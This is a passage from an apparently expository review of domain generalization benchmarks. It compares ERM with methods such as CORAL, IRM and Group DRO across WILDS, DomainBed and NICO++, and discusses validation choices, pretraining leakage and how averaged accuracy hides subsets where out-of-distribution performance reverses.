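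| Amazon | 53.8 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | −2.0 | −3.6 | −2.0 |

Methods that use domain labels beat ERM in only four of the 28 comparisons. Three of those are on CivilComments, where weighting toxic and non-toxic comments equally achieves nearly the same gain. The fourth is on iWildCam, where CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points, about 2.4 standard errors with only three seeds.

The losses are much larger than in DomainBed, and tuning may be one reason. In DomainBed, every method had its own search over all its settings. Koh and colleagues generally tuned settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods. They tried three penalty weights for CORAL and four for IRM, and left Group DRO's step size at its default. This favors ERM, so a full search might shrink some of the losses. But the other methods did not clearly outperform ERM in DomainBed even with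 a full search, so one is unlikely to produce large gains here.

Koh and colleagues note that most of these methods, including CORAL, were designed for other problems. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that methods fail for different reasons on different datasets. On Colored MNIST, most methods make their features invariant across the training domains, but the invariance does not extend to the test domain. On Camelyon17, invariance itself makes the features less useful at new hospitals. A stronger invariance penalty might therefore help on Colored MNIST but would worsen the problem on Camelyon17.

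### Validation on familiar or new domains

DomainBed and WILDS disagree about how to choose a model. ID validation worked better in DomainBed, where ERM averaged 67.0% with it and 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. Koh and colleagues instead use OOD validation, on domains absent from both the training and test sets. They compared it with ID validation on six datasets. The table gives ERM's score on the test domains, with standard deviations in parentheses. (A few scores differ slightly from those in the main comparison.)

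| Dataset | Chosen by ID validation | Chosen by OOD validation |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| iWildCam | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| FMoW | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) |
| PovertyMap | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) |
| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) |

OOD validation was better on three datasets and equal on the other three, but none of the gains was as large as two standard errors. On Camelyon17, for example, the gain was 4.5 points with a standard error of about 2.6.

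The choice of validation set also changes how harmful a shift appears. On Camelyon17, with the same data and network, the model chosen by ID validation had 98.7% accuracy at the training hospitals and 65.8% at the test hospital, a drop of 32.9 points. The model chosen by OOD validation had 93.2% and 70.3%, a drop of 22.9 points.

Koh and colleagues suggest that OOD validation works better in WILDS than in DomainBed because WILDS datasets tend to have many more domains. DomainBed's domains can also be very different from one another, so a model's accuracy on cartoons may poorly predict its accuracy on photographs. Koh and colleagues add that the two studies used somewhat different procedures.

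The number of domains matters in DomainBed, particularly for Colored MNIST, which has only three. With one domain for testing and another for validation, each trial network trains on a single domain and cannot learn that color is unreliable. ERM's accuracy on Colored MNIST falls from 52.0% with ID validation to 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation. This drop accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points that ERM loses on average across the seven datasets. On the other six, ID validation is better by an average of only 0.8 points, so the two benchmarks disagree less than their averages suggest.

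But a large number of domains cannot explain the result on Camelyon17, where OOD validation gained the most even though there was only one validation hospital. Similarity between domains explains it better, since slides from two hospitals have more in common than a cartoon and a photograph. The validation hospital only helped to choose among versions of ERM, though, and did not predict how the four methods ranked at the test hospital.

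The WILDS comparison also leaves out an advantage of ID validation, which doesn't require keeping whole domains out of training. On Camelyon17, someone using ID validation could train on four hospitals instead of three, but Koh and colleagues used the same three for both approaches. The result might have been different if they had added the fourth hospital to the training data for ID validation.

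ID validation is most dangerous when OOD performance falls as ID performance rises. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases of this on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. In such cases, choosing the model with the best ID score would select one of the worst models for new domains.

### Two test domains at a time in NICO++

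DomainBed tests each trained model on a single domain. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *NICO++*, consider this a compromise forced by datasets with only four to six domains, because a model in real use may be applied under many different conditions. Their dataset has about 232,000 photographs in 80 classes, with ten domains common to all classes, such as "grass", "water" and "dim". Instead of taking domain labels from metadata, they searched the web for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass" and required two annotators to agree on the class and domain of each picture. This takes a lot of work, but the labels describe something visible in the picture, unlike a hospital's name.

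They also propose two measures of how domains differ. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, and concept shift is a change in the correct label for a given input. Let $L_{\text{tr}}(h_1,h_2)$ be the average disagreement between two classifiers on training inputs, $L_{\text{te}}$ the same on test inputs, and $f_{\text{tr}}$ and $f_{\text{te}}$ the correct labeling rules in the two domains. The measures are

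$$M_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{h_1,h_2}\big|L_{\text{tr}}(h_1,h_2)-L_{\text{te}}(h_1,h_2)\big|, \qquad M_{\text{cpt}} = \max\big\{L_{\text{tr}}(f_{\text{tr}},f_{\text{te}}),\; L_{\text{te}}(f_{\text{tr}},f_{\text{te}})\big\}.$$

The covariate shift $M_{\text{cov}}$ measures how much the disagreement between any two classifiers can change when the inputs change. The concept shift $M_{\text{cpt}}$ is the share of inputs that the two domains' rules label differently, measured in the domain where that share is larger. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model's test error is at least $M_{\text{cpt}} - M_{\text{cov}}$ minus its training error. They conclude that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift, which makes the task hard, and a small concept shift, which keeps it solvable.

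| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.192 |
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.612 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.523 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.505 |

Zhang and colleagues also plot iWildCam and FMoW, which both have less covariate shift and more concept shift than NICO++. By this standard, the two WILDS datasets are worse benchmarks than NICO++.

However, the estimates of concept shift are doubtful. The correct labeling rules are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues use models trained on each domain instead. A network trained on photographs may fail to recognize a sketch of a dog, and the measure then counts this error as concept shift even though the correct label is the same in both domains. The estimates for PACS imply that a model that fits its training data perfectly should get at least 21% of the test images wrong. ERM got only 14% wrong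 in DomainBed, so the concept shift of PACS is probably smaller than 0.537. Estimates for wildlife cameras could have the same problem, since a network trained on one camera's few species cannot name the other species that another camera records.

Zhang and colleagues ranked methods on the six public domains, testing on two at a time and training on the other four. They also ran a "flexible" test, in which each class has its own mix of domains. In the random version of this test, a background can be misleadingly linked to a class, while the compositional version avoids such links for the most common backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

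| Method | Same domains for all classes | Flexible, random | Flexible, compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 74.2 | 78.0 |
| IRM | 77.4 | – | – |
| Group DRO | 77.5 | – | – |
| CORAL | 78.6 | – | – |
| SagNet | 78.8 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| SWAD | 78.9 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| EoA | 79.2 | 76.2 | 79.6 |

ERM ranks 15th of 20 methods in the first column, although the best method, EoA, is less than two points ahead. IRM and Group DRO are level with ERM, and CORAL is 1.3 points ahead of it. EoA averages each network's weights during training and combines several of the averaged networks, without using domain labels.

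Six test domains make CORAL's lead much easier to assess than any difference on Camelyon17. CORAL beat ERM in all six, by between 0.6 and 2.2 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.56, so the 95% interval for the mean difference is

$$1.26 \pm 2.57 \times \frac{0.56}{\sqrt 6} \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.8 \text{ points}.$$

The same calculation for the two held-out hospitals gave an interval more than 150 points wide. The interval for NICO++ is somewhat too narrow, because the training sets overlap and each model was tested on two domains. It also applies only to backgrounds and lighting like those Zhang and colleagues chose. Still, a small advantage that recurs in six domains is better evidence for a method than a large advantage in one hospital.

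SagNet, which tries to make a network rely less on image style, beat ERM by 1.45 points when all classes had the same domains but did worse than ERM in both flexible tests. SWAD, which averages weights to find solutions whose loss barely changes when the weights change, did worse than ERM in one of them. The ranking can therefore change within one image collection, depending on which domains each class appears in. The flexible tests are closer to most domains defined by metadata, since cameras record different species and hospitals treat different patients. CORAL was not included in these tests, so its lead may not hold there.

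Results on NICO++ also vary less between seeds. ERM's standard deviation was 0.10 points on NICO++ and 0.82 on PACS. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller concept shift, though a larger dataset could have the same effect.

### A ranking that depends on pretraining

Yu, Zhang and colleagues, who worked in the same department as the NICO++ researchers, pursued the same idea in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023). They worried that information about the test domain leaks into the results in two ways.

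Even researchers who follow DomainBed's rules can use what they know about the test data to narrow the range of settings in advance. Yu and colleagues measured how much this could help by comparing ID validation with a choice based directly on test accuracy. For three NICO++ domains, the possible gain was 1.26 points when they chose settings separately for each test domain and 0.72 when they had to use the same settings for all three. Across four such groups of domains, requiring shared settings reduced the possible gain by 35% to 79%. Settings that suit one domain rarely suit two others as well, so testing the same settings on several domains leaves less to gain from knowing the test data.

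Pretraining is the other source of leakage. DomainBed's networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and some test domains also consist of photographs. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy, while training the whole network gave 65.5%. Office-Home scores may therefore mostly reflect how well a method preserves the features it started with. The same could be true on iWildCam, where the frozen DINOv3 network beat a fully trained one. Yu and colleagues recommend self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels, or no pretraining at all.

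They then ranked ten methods again, using self-supervised pretraining and, on NICO++ and DomainNet, testing on two domains at a time. The table gives the ranks of eight of the ten methods.

| Method | Old ranking | New, ResNet-50 | New, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CORAL | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fishr | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| SagNet | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| ERM | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| RSC | 7 | 2 | 2 |
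| Group DRO | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| IRM | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Fishr and SagNet, which aim for some form of invariance across domains, fell below ERM. RSC, which forces a network to predict without the features it relies on most, rose from seventh to second. CORAL stayed near the top, consistent with the result on NICO++.

Yu and colleagues changed both the pretraining and the number of test domains, so the new ranking does not separate their effects. At least some of the change in ranking did not come from the number of test domains, because on PACS, where they still tested on one domain at a time, SagNet went from 0.8 points above ERM to 1.6 points below it with the ResNet-50.

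Ranks also make small differences look large. With the vision transformer, the methods ranked second to ninth averaged between 71.2% and 72.0%, so a method could move up seven places by gaining less than one percentage point. SWAD's lead over second place was larger, at 1.8 points.

The new rankings leave out Terra Incognita because its results varied too much from run to run. It was DomainBed's only dataset with cameras as domains, so this re-evaluation has little bearing on metadata labels. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) applies the DomainBed approach to models that combine several kinds of input. It compares nine methods on six datasets using the same networks, splits and tuning, and also tests them with one kind of input corrupted or missing.

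### What an average over the test set can hide

Average performance can hide a failure in one domain, especially when the test domains vary widely. In Colored MNIST, the link between color and label is reversed in one of the three domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do well in the other two domains and badly in that one. Adding a fourth domain with the usual link left a large gap between performance in the worst domain and the median. Adding one with the reversed link made performance much more similar across domains. How robust a method looks therefore depends on which domains the benchmark includes.

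On datasets such as FMoW, ID accuracy closely predicts OOD accuracy, a pattern that Miller and colleagues call "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) proves that this pattern disappears when a shift is of the kind that exposes reliance on misleading clues. A benchmark that shows the pattern is therefore unsuitable for testing that reliance, and most of the leading datasets examined in the paper show it. Accuracy on the line in these benchmarks is thus not evidence that misleading clues do little harm in practice, although people often interpret it that way because they expect a model that relied on such clues to have high ID accuracy and low OOD accuracy.

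*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) presents an earlier version of the argument, with the condition that the misleading correlation must reverse or become much weaker in the test data. The correlation involving chest drains fails this condition when the test hospital uses them as often as the training hospital does. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses the same example and lists the researchers' advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line and to be wary of averages across datasets.

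But "misspecified" is too strong a word for some purposes. A hospital that wants to predict how well a model will do there needs a test on typical hospitals, even if they all use drains. A benchmark can be good for that prediction even when it is useless for finding out which clues the model relies on.

Accuracy on the line can also be a product of averaging. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of a test set where the relationship reverses. They trained between 710 and 4,200 varied models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for $S$ examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. It gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, collects the weights in $\mathbf{s}$, and minimizes

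$$\operatorname{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\mathbf{s}}\big) + \lambda\big(S - \lVert \mathbf{s}\rVert_1\big)^2,$$

where the second term keeps the total weight close to $S$. The search uses no metadata.

The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation below −0.3.

| Dataset | Domain | Test examples | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
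| CivilComments | demographic group | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 |
| VLCS | source collection | 2,656 | 800 |
| Terra Incognita | camera | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS | picture style | 3,929 | 250 |

On the full set of chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. On the subset of 55,000, it was −0.60. (The patch counts show that the two Camelyon17 hospitals are not the ones that WILDS holds out, so those results do not apply directly to the official test score.)

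At the test camera in Terra Incognita, the correlation between models' performance on the training cameras and on the test camera was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 pictures. Models that did better on the training cameras thus tended to do worse on this harder subset, which a single score for the test camera would not show. Bobcats in the subset tend to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those in the excluded pictures appear in daylight at the center of the picture, as in the training data.

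An obvious objection is that OODSelect finds reversals because it looks for them. A little algebra shows how far this is true. Let $x_i$ be the ID accuracy of model $i$, and let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if the model is right on example $j$ and 0 if it is wrong. Ignoring the transformation that Salaudeen and colleagues apply to accuracies, the covariance between ID accuracy and accuracy on a subset $S$ is

$$\operatorname{Cov}\Big(x_i,\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} Z_{ij}\Big) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} c_j, \qquad c_j = \operatorname{Cov}(x_i, Z_{ij}).$$

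Choosing the examples with the lowest $c_j$ always lowers the average. Even if the models' successes on individual examples were unrelated to ID accuracy, about half of the $c_j$ would be negative by chance, and a search could find a large subset with a negative correlation.

To guard against reversals due to chance, Salaudeen and colleagues measure the final correlation on models they did not use to select the examples, where such a reversal would disappear. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets of the same size and was near zero on subsets of the most often misclassified examples, so general difficulty does not explain the reversals either. When they selected examples with one family of networks and tested on another, the strength of the correlations changed, but the conclusion for chest X-rays held.

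These checks show that the reversals hold for other models trained on the same data, but they do not identify the cause. Mislabeled images could produce the same pattern, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and disagree with a wrong label. Mislabeling could be a factor for the 250 pictures in PACS, but it seems unlikely to explain 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays. Hospital systems may also differ in what they count as a finding, which could explain the X-ray result. Patient records explain it only partly. A group of conditions labeled "pleural other" was more common in the selected X-rays (68%) than in the full set (61%). For tissue slides, Salaudeen and colleagues could not say what the selected images have in common.

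A correlation also says how consistently accuracy falls and nothing about how far. Suppose that each extra point of ID accuracy costs 0.1 points on 77% of the test set and gains two points on the remaining 23%. The change in overall accuracy per point is then

$$0.77 \times (-0.1) + 0.23 \times 2 \approx 0.38.$$

A model with ten more points of in-distribution accuracy would be nearly four points better overall and one point worse on the large subset. Most users would accept that trade unless the patients in the subset most needed the diagnosis.

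The models in this study differed in architecture, pretraining and settings. Salaudeen and colleagues did not compare ERM with CORAL, IRM or Group DRO on the subsets, so it is still unknown whether methods that use domain labels would rank higher there. They have published the subsets, so others can make that comparison without repeating the search.
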